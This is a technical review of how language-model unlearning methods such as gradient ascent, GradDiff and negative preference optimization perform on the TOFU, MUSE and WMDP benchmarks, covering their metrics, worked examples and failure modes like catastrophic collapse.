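# How language-model unlearning methods perform across privacy, copyright and hazardous-knowledge settings

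## What unlearning is asked to do in three settings, and how success is measured

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it loses chosen data or knowledge and keeps the rest. Researchers first studied it for classifiers, largely because privacy laws gave people a right to have their data deleted. The problem is harder for large language models because training spreads what a model learns from one document over billions of weights, mixed with what it learns from every other document, so there is no single record to delete.

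Three kinds of request motivate unlearning research. A private individual, mentioned in one Wikipedia article, finds that a chatbot answers questions about her and wants her data erased. A publisher finds that a model can continue one of its novels word for word and wants the book removed. A developer about to release a model finds that it contains a good deal of knowledge about making pathogens more transmissible and wants it removed. *ICCU* (Pan and Wang, 2026) names all three motives and adds that requests can arrive at any point while a model is in use.

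The obvious remedy is to delete the documents and retrain the model, but developers can rarely afford to. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks spending on AI, estimated that about $500 million of OpenAI's 2024 computing budget went to the final training runs of released models such as GPT-4.5. The group had earlier projected that the largest single runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027 if the trend in costs continued. No developer will spend anything like that much to remove one person's biography, especially when another request may come a month later.

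Retraining is expensive, and it also requires the whole original training set and a way to find every relevant document in it. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, describe this as sometimes infeasible. Deleting the text of a famous novel, for example, would leave behind the reviews, fan pages and news stories that discuss it.

### The shared objective

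Most methods that change a model's weights start from two collections of text: a forget set, which holds the texts or question-answer pairs whose influence the method should remove, and a retain set, which is used to preserve the model's other knowledge. *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) follows the strict definition, in which the retain set is the entire training set minus the forget set. In practice, the retain set is usually a modest sample, and sometimes general text with no particular connection to the original training data.

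The usual formulation combines the two in one quantity to minimize. In the notation of Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, it reads:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \ell_f(\theta; D_f) + \lambda\, \ell_r(\theta; D_r)$$

Here θ is the model's weights, D_f is the forget set and D_r is the retain set. The retain loss ℓ_r is often the standard language-model training loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct next token (a word or piece of a word). A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. The forget loss ℓ_f measures how much of the unwanted material remains in the model, and the method families differ mainly in how they define ℓ_f.

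The weight λ sets how much the retain loss counts relative to the forget loss. Suppose an update lowers the forget loss by 2 and raises the retain loss by 0.5. The total loss falls by 1.5 if λ is 1 but rises by 0.5 if λ is 5, so training will avoid the update at the higher weight. Fan and colleagues searched values of λ from 1 to 5 for each method they tested. A published result for a method therefore reflects one choice of λ, and a different choice can trade forgetting for general ability.

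The formula does not require the forget set to come from the training data. Liu and colleagues point out that developers can also write it themselves, starting from a concept they want the model to forget. The optimization runs the same way, but success means something different, because a model that was never trained on a text cannot be restored to its state before that training.

Where the forget set is real training data, there is a precise ideal: the model that the same training procedure would have produced without it. This is the retrained reference model. Training involves chance (the order of the data, the starting weights), so two retrained models will differ a little from each other, and the definition has to compare distributions of models. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, give the standard form. Unlearning is exact if the distribution of unlearned models equals the distribution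 of retrained ones. It is approximate if

$$\mathrm{Dist}\big(\mathcal{L}(\Theta'), \mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)\big) \le \tau$$

where Θ′ is the unlearned model, Θ_R the retrained one, 𝓛 the distribution of each over repeated runs, and τ a tolerance fixed in advance. Researchers may choose the distance in several ways, and may measure it on the weights or on the outputs. The baseline stays the same throughout.

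### Three benchmarks

Most of the evidence on language models comes from three public tests, each a stand-in for one of the three requests.

| | TOFU | MUSE | WMDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stands in for | Personal data | Copyrighted text | Hazardous knowledge |
| Forget set | Questions and answers about 2, 10 or 20 invented authors | Harry Potter novels (1.1 million tokens) or BBC news articles (0.8 million) | Biology papers; cybersecurity documents from GitHub |
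| Retain set | Questions and answers about the remaining authors | Harry Potter fan wiki (0.5 million tokens) or other BBC articles (1.6 million) | Wikitext, a general corpus |
| Starting model | Fine-tuned on all 200 authors | Fine-tuned on forget and retain sets | Off the shelf |
| Reference model | Fine-tuned on the retain set only | Fine-tuned on the retain set only | None |

Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, had GPT-4 write profiles of 200 fictitious authors, with 20 question-answer pairs for each. The three standard tasks are to forget 1, 5 or 10 percent of the authors (40, 200 or 400 pairs). The typical case they have in mind is a person with a single Wikipedia article. They expect people to use deletion rights mostly over documents that are rare in the training data, and they doubt that forgetting a former president has a clear meaning.

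Because the authors are invented, no model has learned about them in pretraining (the long first stage of training on web text). Maini and colleagues therefore first trained the facts into the models by fine-tuning, a short further round of training. For Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, this raised the word overlap between its answers and the correct ones from 0.36 to 0.98.

Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) did the same with real text in *MUSE*. For the news task, they took a base model released before the BBC published the articles, and for the books task, one whose pretraining data did not include the Harry Potter novels. They then fine-tuned one copy of each model on all the data and another on the retain set alone. Both benchmarks have a reference model only because "retraining" in them means repeating a fine-tuning run, which takes little compute.

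Fan and colleagues compared models before and after the TOFU and MUSE fine-tuning and found substantial drops in their ability to follow instructions. Unlearning on these benchmarks therefore starts from a model that is already somewhat damaged, which makes it harder to tell how the unlearning itself affected general ability. The setup may also be unrealistic, because facts that a model saw repeatedly in the last stage of training may well be easier or harder to remove than facts it learned in pretraining.

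In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) tried to remove knowledge that models already had when their developers released them, so no such preliminary stage was needed. The published version of the benchmark, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. An earlier draft had 4,157, and both figures are cited. Specialists wrote the questions to be closely related to dangerous knowledge without containing it.

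Li and colleagues tested whether this proxy works for biology, but not for the other two subjects. They had withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish. Two models scored about the same on those questions as on the public set, both before and after unlearning, which supports using the proxy for biology.

The forget set contains papers and documents on the same subjects as the questions, but not the questions themselves, so a good result requires the forgetting to carry over to questions the method never saw. Li and colleagues ran unlearning only for biology and cybersecurity, because they were unsure that removing chemistry would be worth the loss of general ability. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still uses this set-up, pairing the domain papers with Wikitext and working directly on pretrained models.

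### Scores for personal data: forget quality and model utility

TOFU's measure of forgetting is based on the truth ratio. For each question, Maini and colleagues take five wrong answers and one paraphrase of the right answer. They compute the model's probability for each answer, adjusted for length, and divide the average for the wrong answers by the probability for the right one. If the wrong answers average 0.02 and the right one gets 0.20, the ratio is 0.1 and the model has evidently learned the fact. A model that was never trained on information about the author should assign right and wrong answers about equal probability, giving a ratio near 1. The researchers use a paraphrase because fine-tuning inflates the probability of the exact wording used in training.

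Forget quality compares the truth ratios of the unlearned model and a reference model over the whole forget set. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test converts the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions into a p-value, roughly the chance of a gap at least that large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. This p-value is the score, so higher is better. Maini and colleagues treat the unlearned model as still distinguishable from the reference when the p-value is below 0.05. In their illustration, comparing a model trained on all the authors with one trained without the forget set gives a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹.

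A p-value depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the gap. If the two curves are 0.2 apart at their widest point, the p-value is about 0.4 on the 40 questions of the 1 percent task, which passes easily. On the 400 questions of the 10 percent task, the same gap gives a p-value of about 0.0000002. Forget-quality scores from different splits therefore cannot be compared directly.

Utility means the model's performance on everything it was not supposed to forget. For TOFU, Maini and colleagues measure the probability of the correct answer, the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, and a rescaled truth ratio. They take each measurement on three sets of questions increasingly distant from the forget set: the remaining invented authors, real authors, and general facts about the world. Model utility is the harmonic mean of the nine results, so a single low score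 reduces it sharply. For example, eight scores of 0.9 and one of 0.05 have an ordinary average of 0.81 but a harmonic mean of 0.31.

### Scores for books and news: memorization and privacy leakage

A rights holder may object to a model reproducing a text or to it knowing the text's contents, and Lee and colleagues score the two separately. For verbatim memorization, they give the model the opening of a passage from the forget set and compare its continuation with the real one using ROUGE-L, which counts the words that two texts share in the same order. If both continuations are ten words long and share six words in the same order, the score is 0.6, printed as 60. For knowledge memorization, they ask questions about the content and score the answers by word overlap with reference answers. They measure utility with the same question-answering score on the retain set.

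On the news articles, the model trained on everything had a verbatim score of 58.4 and a knowledge score of 63.9. The reference model, which never saw the forget set, scored 20.8 and 33.1. Its verbatim score is above zero because any plausible continuation of a news story shares some words with the real one. A method that drives both scores to zero therefore lowers them further than leaving the articles out of training would.

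The third score concerns membership inference, a statistical test of whether a given text was in a model's training data. The test works because models usually have a lower prediction loss on text they were trained on. Its result can matter even when the model reveals none of the text. For example, if someone can show that a patient's record was in the training data of a model for diagnosing one disease, they have learned something about the patient.

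Lee and colleagues test whether an attacker can tell the forget set from similar texts that no version of the model ever saw. They summarize the attack by its AUC. In their convention this is the chance that a randomly chosen forget text looks stranger to the model than a randomly chosen unseen one. An AUC of 0.5 is a coin toss. A value near 0 means that the forget texts look familiar, and a value near 1 means that they look abnormally strange. The privacy-leakage score, PrivLeak, measures the distance from the retrained model:

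$$\text{PrivLeak} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{unlearned}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}$$

On the news articles, the retrained model had an AUC of 0.47. The model before unlearning had an AUC of about 0.001, so its score was (0.001 − 0.47) / 0.47, or −99.8 percent. A method that raised the AUC to 0.94 would score +100 percent. Lee and colleagues accept scores between −5 and +5 percent, which here means an AUC between roughly 0.45 and 0.49.

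A large negative score indicates under-unlearning, meaning that the model's loss on the forget texts is still lower than on text it was never trained on. If the score is large and positive, the model has over-unlearned. Its loss on the forget texts is now higher than on unseen text, and an attacker can take this as a sign that someone tried to erase them. Maximizing loss on the forget set is therefore a poor way to protect privacy. The right stopping point is between these extremes, but a developer without a retrained model has no direct way to find it.

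Lee and colleagues also track how utility changes as the forget set grows and as unlearning requests follow one another, using only the measurements above.

### Scores for hazardous knowledge: WMDP and MMLU

WMDP accuracy is the share of four-option multiple-choice questions that the model gets right. The model's answer is the letter, from A to D, to which it assigns the highest probability. Guessing would score 25 percent, which is the target for unlearning. In tests by Li and colleagues, Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, scored 65.5 percent on biology and 42.9 percent on cybersecurity before unlearning. Its score could therefore fall by about 40 points in biology but only 18 in cybersecurity before reaching the target, so equal drops in the two subjects do not mean equal forgetting. A score far below 25 percent would not show success either, because a model must retain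 some information about the right answers to score so far below chance.

The usual check on utility is MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam in academic subjects, also with four options, so guessing scores about 25 percent. Zephyr-7B scored 58.5 before unlearning, and a fall to 50 would erase about a quarter of its margin above chance. An average over all subjects can also hide damage in those closely related to the target, so Li and colleagues look separately at college biology and virology, and at college computer science and computer security.

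Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with an attack. They claim less for a high score, because a model with one may still be unable to combine what it knows.

### Two different meanings of success

After unlearning personal data or copyrighted text, a model should ideally behave like the reference model retrained without that material. For hazardous knowledge, the ideal is near-chance accuracy on questions about it, regardless of what the model was trained on. The same model can therefore meet one standard and fail the other.

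Unlearning can succeed by one measure and fail by another. If a developer removes a hundred virology papers from the training data and retrains from scratch, the deletion is perfect because the new model is itself the retrained reference. But that model could still score 60 percent on WMDP biology because textbooks and lecture notes cover the same ground, in which case the hazard removal has failed. Similarly, if a model produces gibberish whenever anyone mentions a certain invented author, it has forgotten her completely when measured by wrong answers alone. But a model never trained on her would have offered a fluent guess, so the gibberish departs from the reference and suggests that the original model had learned about her.

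Yoon and colleagues conclude that the word "unlearning" should cover only the first standard, and that WMDP measures the suppression of a capability. Liu and colleagues define the term broadly enough to include both. A more important problem than the choice of word, which Yoon and colleagues document, is that several later papers use the TOFU data without the retrained model and count any failure to reproduce the answer as forgetting. MUSE mixes the two standards, because its privacy score is relative to the retrained model, while on its two memorization scores lower is better. A result on TOFU or MUSE can therefore be evidence of deletion or only of suppressed output, depending on which score the paper reports.

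Wrong answers are even weaker evidence that the training data's influence is gone when the data taught the model a skill. Yoon and colleagues imagine a developer who trained a model on someone else's worked mathematical solutions without permission and must now remove them. A model that can no longer answer those particular problems passes a test that checks only for wrong answers. But if it still solves hard problems of the same kind, and a model retrained without the solutions could not, the data still influence it.

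Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, write that compliance with data-protection law may require real removal, while filtering harmful knowledge may require only suppressing the output. The second claim is doubtful. Li and colleagues proposed unlearning for hazardous knowledge because users can get around a model's refusals, and they wanted a model that lacked the knowledge altogether. On that view, the hazard setting also requires removal, but what must be removed is a body of knowledge, whatever source the model learned it from.

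## Gradient ascent, from private text to books and hazardous knowledge

Ordinary training uses gradient descent, which adjusts a model's weights in steps that lower its loss on the training text. Gradient ascent (GA) takes steps that raise the loss on the forget set, making the unwanted text increasingly unlikely. It is the simplest unlearning method for language models, and several later methods are attempts to fix its flaws.

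### Erasing memorized passages

Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, proposed gradient ascent as a way to handle requests from people who want a developer to delete their personal information. They used GPT-Neo, a family of open models trained on the Pile, an 825-gigabyte collection of text. A public challenge had identified 15,000 passages from the Pile that are fairly easy to extract from such models. They drew 32 of these at random, each 200 tokens long, as the forget set and raised the model's loss on them. Each update used all 32 passages, so one pass over the forget set was a single step.

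Their stopping rule uses two measures. Memorization accuracy is the share of tokens in a passage that the model ranks first, given all the real tokens before them. For extraction likelihood, they cut the passage at each point in turn, let the model continue it, and compute the share of ten-token runs in the continuation that also appear in the real remainder. They averaged both measures over 10,000 passages the model had never trained on, used those averages as thresholds, and stopped when the forget set's averages were no higher. For the largest model, the thresholds were 34.0 percent for memorization accuracy and 5.5 percent for extraction likelihood.

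| Before → after unlearning | 125M parameters | 1.3B | 2.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction likelihood (%) | 30.9 → 1.0 | 67.6 → 1.9 | 70.4 → 1.6 |
| Memorization accuracy (%) | 77.4 → 27.4 | 92.2 → 30.4 | 93.4 → 31.0 |
| Average accuracy on nine tasks (%) | 43.4 → 39.9 | 49.8 → 49.7 | 52.3 → 51.9 |
| Dialogue score | 9.4 → 2.6 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 11.5 → 11.1 |
| Perplexity on Wikitext | 38 → 1,986 | 19 → 27 | 16 → 21 |
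| Average number of steps | 17 | 14 | 11 |

Unlearning the passages took about 11 steps in the largest model and lowered its accuracy by 0.4 points. Training a comparable model from scratch would have taken millions of times more computation.

The other utility measures are less reassuring. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, rose for every model, and about fiftyfold for the smallest. A model that spread its probability evenly over 20 tokens each time would have a perplexity of 20. Jang and colleagues suggest that ascent flattens the model's probabilities but rarely changes which token it ranks first, in which case accuracy tests would miss much of the change. The nine-task average also obscures large changes on individual tasks. In one run, the 1.3B model's accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, fell from 53.8 to 39.4 percent, and in another, its accuracy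 on LAMBADA, a word-prediction test, rose from 57.4 to 67.5 percent.

The stopping rule sets an upper limit on extraction likelihood but no lower limit. The largest model ended with an extraction likelihood of 1.6 percent on the forgotten passages, compared with 5.5 percent for text outside its training data. This suggests over-unlearning, but Jang and colleagues did not run membership inference tests, which could have shown whether an attacker could detect it.

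The damage depended on how much text they erased at once and what kind it was. When they erased 128 passages together, the 2.7B model's average accuracy fell to between 35 and 50 percent, depending on which passages were drawn. When they erased the same number in four successive groups of 32, accuracy hardly fell, and the later groups took only a step or two each. To compare kinds of text, they took eight passages from each of eight sources and ran ten steps of gradient ascent on the 1.3B model. Erasing emails from the energy company Enron lowered average accuracy by 0.4 points, compared with 1.9 for passages from books and 4.5 for patent texts. They observed that erasing text with a regular pattern, such as a list of email addresses, generally did less harm than erasing running prose.

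### An early contradiction

Two months later, *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) reported a very different result. The researchers wanted to stop GPT-2 Large, an older open model, from producing toxic text, and they tried gradient ascent as a comparison for their own method. The forget set was online comments that raters had scored above 0.8 for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1. After ascent, an automatic classifier judged none of the model's outputs toxic, down from 4.8 percent. But the model's perplexity on Wikitext rose from 16.4 to more than 10 billion. Guessing uniformly from GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens would give a perplexity of about 50,000. The model did far worse than that because it gave almost no probability to the tokens that actually came next.

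In 2024, Lee and colleagues contrasted the little damage done by erasing Enron emails with the severe damage done by erasing toxic comments, but they did not explain the difference. Enron emails did the least damage of the eight sources that Jang and colleagues tried, so the contrast would be smaller with patents. The two groups also emphasized different measures. Even Jang and colleagues found some damage on perplexity, which rose from 16 to 21, but this is far less than the rise from 16 to 10 billion with toxic comments.

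The experiments differed in several ways at once:

- **Amount of data.** Jang and colleagues erased 1,600 tokens of Enron email at a time, or 6,400 tokens in their main runs. Ilharco and colleagues used a whole category of comments.
- **Number of steps.** Jang and colleagues took one step per pass and stopped when the passages no longer looked memorized. Ilharco and colleagues reused the settings for ordinary fine-tuning, which meant five passes in batches of 32, with a new step for every batch and no test for when to stop.
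- **Breadth of the target.** A memorized list of addresses is a narrow thing to remove. Toxic comments consist mostly of ordinary words in ordinary grammar, and making them unlikely makes much other English unlikely too.

No one varied these factors one at a time across the two set-ups, so how much each contributed is uncertain. There is good evidence, however, that it matters how far the weights move. Ilharco and colleagues also ran ascent on image classifiers, where it again destroyed general accuracy. They then averaged the ruined model's weights with the original's in varying proportions. Partway back to the original weights, the classifier had recovered much of its general accuracy but still did badly on the task they wanted it to forget, so ascent had evidently moved the weights in a useful direction but much too far. The trade-off between forgetting and general accuracy was even better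 than with their own method.

### Why the model keeps drifting

According to the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), gradient ascent on the forget set is not the inverse of the original training process, although the intuition behind the method is that it undoes training. The simplest reason is that ascent has no stopping point. Training lowers the loss −log p, where p is the probability of the correct token, and this loss cannot fall below zero. Gradient ascent raises the same loss, which has no upper limit. Cutting p from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the loss by 2.3, and so does cutting it from 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻²¹, although no user could notice the second change.

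An objective without a floor would do little harm if the steps shrank as the text became unlikely. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, show that they do not, using a linear softmax classifier. Such a model computes a score for each possible answer by multiplying the input features x by that answer's weights, and converts the scores into probabilities. For the weights θ_y of the answer to be forgotten, the gradient is

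$$\nabla_{\theta_y} \log p = (1 - p)\,x$$

In ordinary training, the same factor, 1 − p, approaches zero as the model learns the answer, so the updates shrink. In gradient ascent, p approaches zero and the factor approaches one, so the updates are largest on examples the model has already forgotten.

In a small example with two possible answers, features of length 1 and a learning rate of 0.5, the forgotten answer's score minus the other answer's score falls by 1 − p at each step. Suppose the model also has a fact worth keeping, which it gets right with probability 0.95. The fact's features overlap slightly with those of the forgotten example (an inner product of 0.1), so each step moves its score a tenth as far.

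| Steps | Score difference, forgotten fact | Probability of forgotten fact | Size of next step | Probability of retained fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| 5 | −3.7 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| 10 | −8.6 | 0.0002 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| 30 | −28.6 | 4 × 10⁻¹³ | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| 100 | −98.6 | 10⁻⁴³ | 1.00 | 0.001 |

After ten steps, the model has forgotten the unwanted fact with little damage to the retained fact. The next 90 steps bring no benefit and destroy the retained fact. Zhang and colleagues prove the general pattern for a two-class logistic model whose forget examples overlap little. Under gradient ascent, the distance from the starting weights grows in proportion to the number of steps, whereas under their own bounded loss, negative preference optimization (NPO), it grows only with the logarithm of that number.

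*Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) traces the same problem in a real language model to the factor 1/p in the gradient of log p, which equals (1/p)∇p. The factor is 2 for a token with probability 0.5 and 1,000 for one with probability 0.001. In a softmax model, ∇p shrinks along with p, so the factor cancels that shrinkage rather than making the step 500 times larger. The push on forgotten tokens therefore stays at full strength.

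Wang and colleagues used the inner product of the two gradients to measure whether each update for the forget set would also raise the loss on other data. In Llama-2-7B, gradient ascent on TOFU's 5 percent split harmed performance on the other data about as much as it erased the target. The harm was worst between steps 20 and 40 of about 60, and it was larger in the early layers, which they associate with general knowledge, than in the middle and late ones.

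They also tested the diagnosis by multiplying each token's loss by a power of its own probability, so that forgotten tokens stop contributing. With this change, the model kept its utility on the same split. It still failed the comparison with the retrained reference model, so preventing the drift is not enough to achieve deletion.

### Collapse on the fictitious authors

In practice, gradient ascent causes a rapid loss of utility during unlearning, which Zhang and colleagues named catastrophic collapse. In 2024 they ran gradient ascent on Llama-2-7B-chat for ten passes over TOFU's 5 percent split. Forget quality rose briefly but never reached the 0.05 they required, then fell to a tiny value. Utility quickly dropped to zero. The model's predictions moved far from those of the original, and its answers turned to gibberish.

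Forget quality gets worse even as the model loses everything, because the score measures resemblance to the retrained reference model, which gives fluent wrong answers. As the unlearned model goes from knowing the authors to producing gibberish, it first becomes more like that reference and then less like it.

On the 1 percent split, gradient ascent gave its best result at the sixth step. A developer could in principle stop there, but Zhang and colleagues found that the best stopping point varied from case to case without a clear pattern. Measuring forget quality also requires a retrained model, which a developer outside a benchmark does not have. The stopping rule of Jang and colleagues avoids that requirement by comparing the passages to be forgotten with unseen text. It worked in their setting partly because those passages initially scored far above the unseen text.

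### What retain training repairs

The obvious remedy is to train on the retain set at the same time. GradDiff, short for gradient difference, does this by minimizing

$$-\,\ell(D_f) + \lambda\,\ell(D_r)$$

where ℓ is the ordinary training loss and λ is the weight on the retain set. Whenever ascent begins to damage the retained data, the second term pushes back. In the two-answer example above, it would restore the retained fact as the steps wore it down.

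The first term still has no lower bound. If the forget loss rises from 10 to 100 while the retain loss rises from 1 to 20, the total falls from −9 to −80 with λ at 1, so training continues toward the ruined model. With λ at 5, the total rises from −5 to 0, and training avoids that change. A higher λ penalizes damage more heavily, but a large enough rise in the forget loss can still outweigh the penalty. The second term also protects only what the retain set represents.

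Zhang and colleagues found that GradDiff's forget quality changed much as plain ascent's did on TOFU's 5 and 10 percent splits, peaking below 0.05 and then falling steeply. In 2025, Wang and colleagues tried a related safeguard, a penalty for changing the model's predictions on retained data. Ascent with this penalty reduced the model's utility from 0.63 to 0.54 on the 1 percent split and to zero on the 5 and 10 percent splits. Every run made five passes, so larger splits also meant more steps, and these results do not separate the effect of data from the effect of steps.

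Even when GradDiff is stable, it aims at the wrong model for deletion. Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail (2026), in *Loss is Not Behavior*, work this out exactly for linear regression, where the model predicts a number and the loss is half the squared error. They give the forget loss a weight ρ, so a large ρ corresponds to a small λ. At ρ = 0 the objective is simply retraining on the retain set, which is already the ideal. Any ascent on top of that pushes the model past it. For a single forget example, their formula for the overshoot reduces to

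$$\text{prediction}_{\text{GradDiff}} - \text{prediction}_{\text{retrained}} = \frac{a}{1-a}\,e, \qquad a = \frac{\rho k}{n}$$

Here e is the retrained model's error on the example, n is the number of training examples, and k measures how distinctive the example is, given the retained data. Suppose the value to forget is 5 and a model retrained without it would predict 3, an error of −2. GradDiff predicts 2.8 with a = 0.1, 1 with a = 0.5, and −15 with a = 0.9. At a = 1, the objective has no minimum.

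The error on retained data follows a similar formula and grows with the overlap between the two sets. Zhao and colleagues extend the analysis to neural networks only as a local approximation. They also trained small networks on images of handwritten digits and compared several unlearning methods whose forget loss matched the retrained model's. The methods' outputs still differed from each other and from the retrained model's, so a developer cannot confirm deletion by tuning the forget loss to the right value.

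### Books and hazardous knowledge

Copyright requests are much larger than the ones gradient ascent was designed for. The Harry Potter forget set in MUSE has 1.1 million tokens, about 170 times as many as the 32 passages in Jang and colleagues' main runs. With batches the size of those 32 passages, one pass over the novels would take about 170 steps, whereas a few dozen steps were enough to ruin a model on TOFU. Splitting the text into groups helped with 128 short passages, but it has not been shown to help with whole novels. Lee and colleagues tested eight methods, including gradient ascent, and concluded that existing methods work poorly for both large removals and successive requests.

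Hazardous knowledge is more like the toxic comments than the emails, because the target is a whole body of knowledge. The stopping rule for memorized text is of little use here, because a model may never have memorized the papers in the WMDP forget set. It could then satisfy the rule before unlearning begins and still answer the questions.

Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning*, examined a model's answers after GradDiff unlearning on WMDP biology. The model had lost the hazardous knowledge, but also knowledge it was supposed to keep. It produced nonsense, such as strings of repeated symbols, instead of answers or refusals. Sample answers cannot show how often such failures occur, although Liao and colleagues report that they recur across several datasets. They attribute the failures to the lack of any instruction about what lies outside the target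 or how the model should respond to questions within it. The drift described above would produce the same symptoms, and their case study does not distinguish between the two explanations.

A model that has collapsed completely would score at chance on WMDP, which is the target for unlearning, so it would look like a success on that benchmark alone. It would also score at chance on MMLU, so a low WMDP score means little without the MMLU score. A developer who wants to release a useful model can't use a method that causes this collapse, even though the hazardous knowledge is no longer available.

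## Negative preference optimization and other bounded losses

Gradient ascent ruins a model because it keeps making full-strength updates on text the model has already forgotten. Negative preference optimization (NPO), which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2024, updates the model in the same direction but makes the updates smaller as the unwanted answer becomes unlikely. Most later bounded losses are modifications of NPO.

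### From preference training to a forgetting loss

NPO comes from direct preference optimization (DPO), a method for training chatbots on human comparisons. For a prompt x, a person has marked one answer, y_w, as better than another, y_l. DPO raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, measuring both changes from a frozen copy of the original model, π_ref:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\frac{1}{\beta}\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

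Here σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), and β is a positive number that sets how sharply the loss responds to a change in probability.

An unlearning request supplies only the bad answer. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat each answer in the forget set as y_l and drop the term for y_w. Let r be the answer's current probability divided by its original probability. After they double the scale, the loss for one answer is

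$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma(-\beta\log r) = \frac{2}{\beta}\log\!\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right)$$

Unlearning starts at r = 1, where the loss is (2/β) log 2, or about 13.9 with β at 0.1. As the answer becomes less likely, r and the loss both approach zero, and the loss can never fall below it. The 1 inside the logarithm creates this floor. Without it, the loss would be 2 log r, which is the gradient ascent loss apart from constants.

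The same thing happens as β goes to zero, because r^β then stays close to 1 however far r falls. After subtracting the starting value, which does not affect training, the limit is

$$\lim_{\beta\to 0}\left[\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} - \frac{2}{\beta}\log 2\right] = \log r$$

and minimizing log r is gradient ascent. The gradient shows what a positive β changes:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2r^{\beta}}{1 + r^{\beta}}\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y|x)$$

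The first factor is a weight on the second, which is the gradient-ascent update. With β at 0.1, the weight is 1 at r = 1, about 0.54 at r = e⁻¹⁰ and about 0.013 at r = e⁻⁵⁰. Because r compares the probabilities of whole answers, it can get this small without extreme changes to individual tokens. If every token of a 50-token answer falls to 37 percent of its original probability, r is e⁻⁵⁰ and the update is almost zero.

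Zhang and colleagues proved that drift under NPO is logarithmic. It is also roughly proportional to 1/β, so a larger β slows it. The table shows NPO applied to the earlier two-answer example, in which the model must forget one fact and keep another that overlaps with it slightly. Each cell gives the probability of the forgotten fact, then that of the retained one.

| Steps | Gradient ascent | NPO, β = 0.1 | NPO, β = 1 |
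|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0002 / 0.89 | 0.0006 / 0.90 | 0.03 / 0.93 |
| 100 | 10⁻⁴³ / 0.001 | 10⁻¹³ / 0.50 | 0.003 / 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁴³⁴ / 10⁻⁴² | 10⁻²³ / 0.08 | 0.0003 / 0.89 |

These values of β do not apply to a language model, whose answers are dozens of tokens long. But the example shows that NPO with a small β can destroy the retained fact, given enough steps.

*Distribution Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that because NPO drops the preferred answer, it gives the model no positive signal, and nothing in the loss determines what the model should say instead. The alternative is to keep the DPO loss and use "I don't know" as the preferred answer. Zhang and colleagues tried this on TOFU, and the models tended to claim ignorance of common facts as well.

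### NPO on the fictitious authors

Zhang and colleagues ran NPO on Llama-2-7B-chat for ten passes over each TOFU forget set, alone and with each of two methods for protecting performance on the retain set. On the 1 percent split, all three versions came close to the maximum forget quality of 1, although some older methods also passed the 0.05 threshold. On the 5 percent split, only the NPO versions passed. On the 10 percent split, only NPO with ordinary training on the retain set passed while keeping most of the model's utility. Its answers about the forgotten authors were fluent but wrong, much as a retrained model's would be.

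These results are averages over five runs, but each method's score comes from the pass where its forget quality peaked, and a developer could not identify that pass in practice. The choice of pass matters less for NPO than for gradient ascent, because NPO's forget quality levelled off after several passes instead of dropping sharply.

Retain training also improved forgetting, which surprised the researchers. On the 10 percent split, forget quality and utility both rose as the weight on retain training increased from 0 to 2, but forget quality fell at higher weights. They conjecture that retain training preserves the form of an answer while NPO removes its facts, which makes the output resemble that of a retrained model, whose answers are well formed but factually wrong.

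They then tested much larger forget sets than the standard tasks use. With 20 or 30 percent of the authors to forget, NPO with retain training was the only method to pass. With 50 percent, its forget quality reached only about 0.001 until they raised the retain weight to 5. It then passed with utility above 0.55, and a weight of 12 achieved the same with 90 percent. The evidence for these large removals is weaker than these results suggest, because they computed forget quality only on questions from the standard 10 percent split, which covers just 20 of the 180 authors to forget in the 90 percent task.

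### The case against the reference model

*Simplicity Prevails* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024), co-written by three of the four people who introduced NPO, argued that NPO measures forgetting against the wrong baseline, a problem it calls reference-model bias. NPO weights each answer by how far its probability has fallen from its original value, but how far it needs to fall depends on where it started. Suppose one answer starts at a probability of 0.9 and another at 0.001, and both fall by a factor of e¹⁰. With β at 0.1, both get a weight of 0.54, even though the second was unlikely from the start and is now at 0.00000005, compared with 0.00004 for the first.

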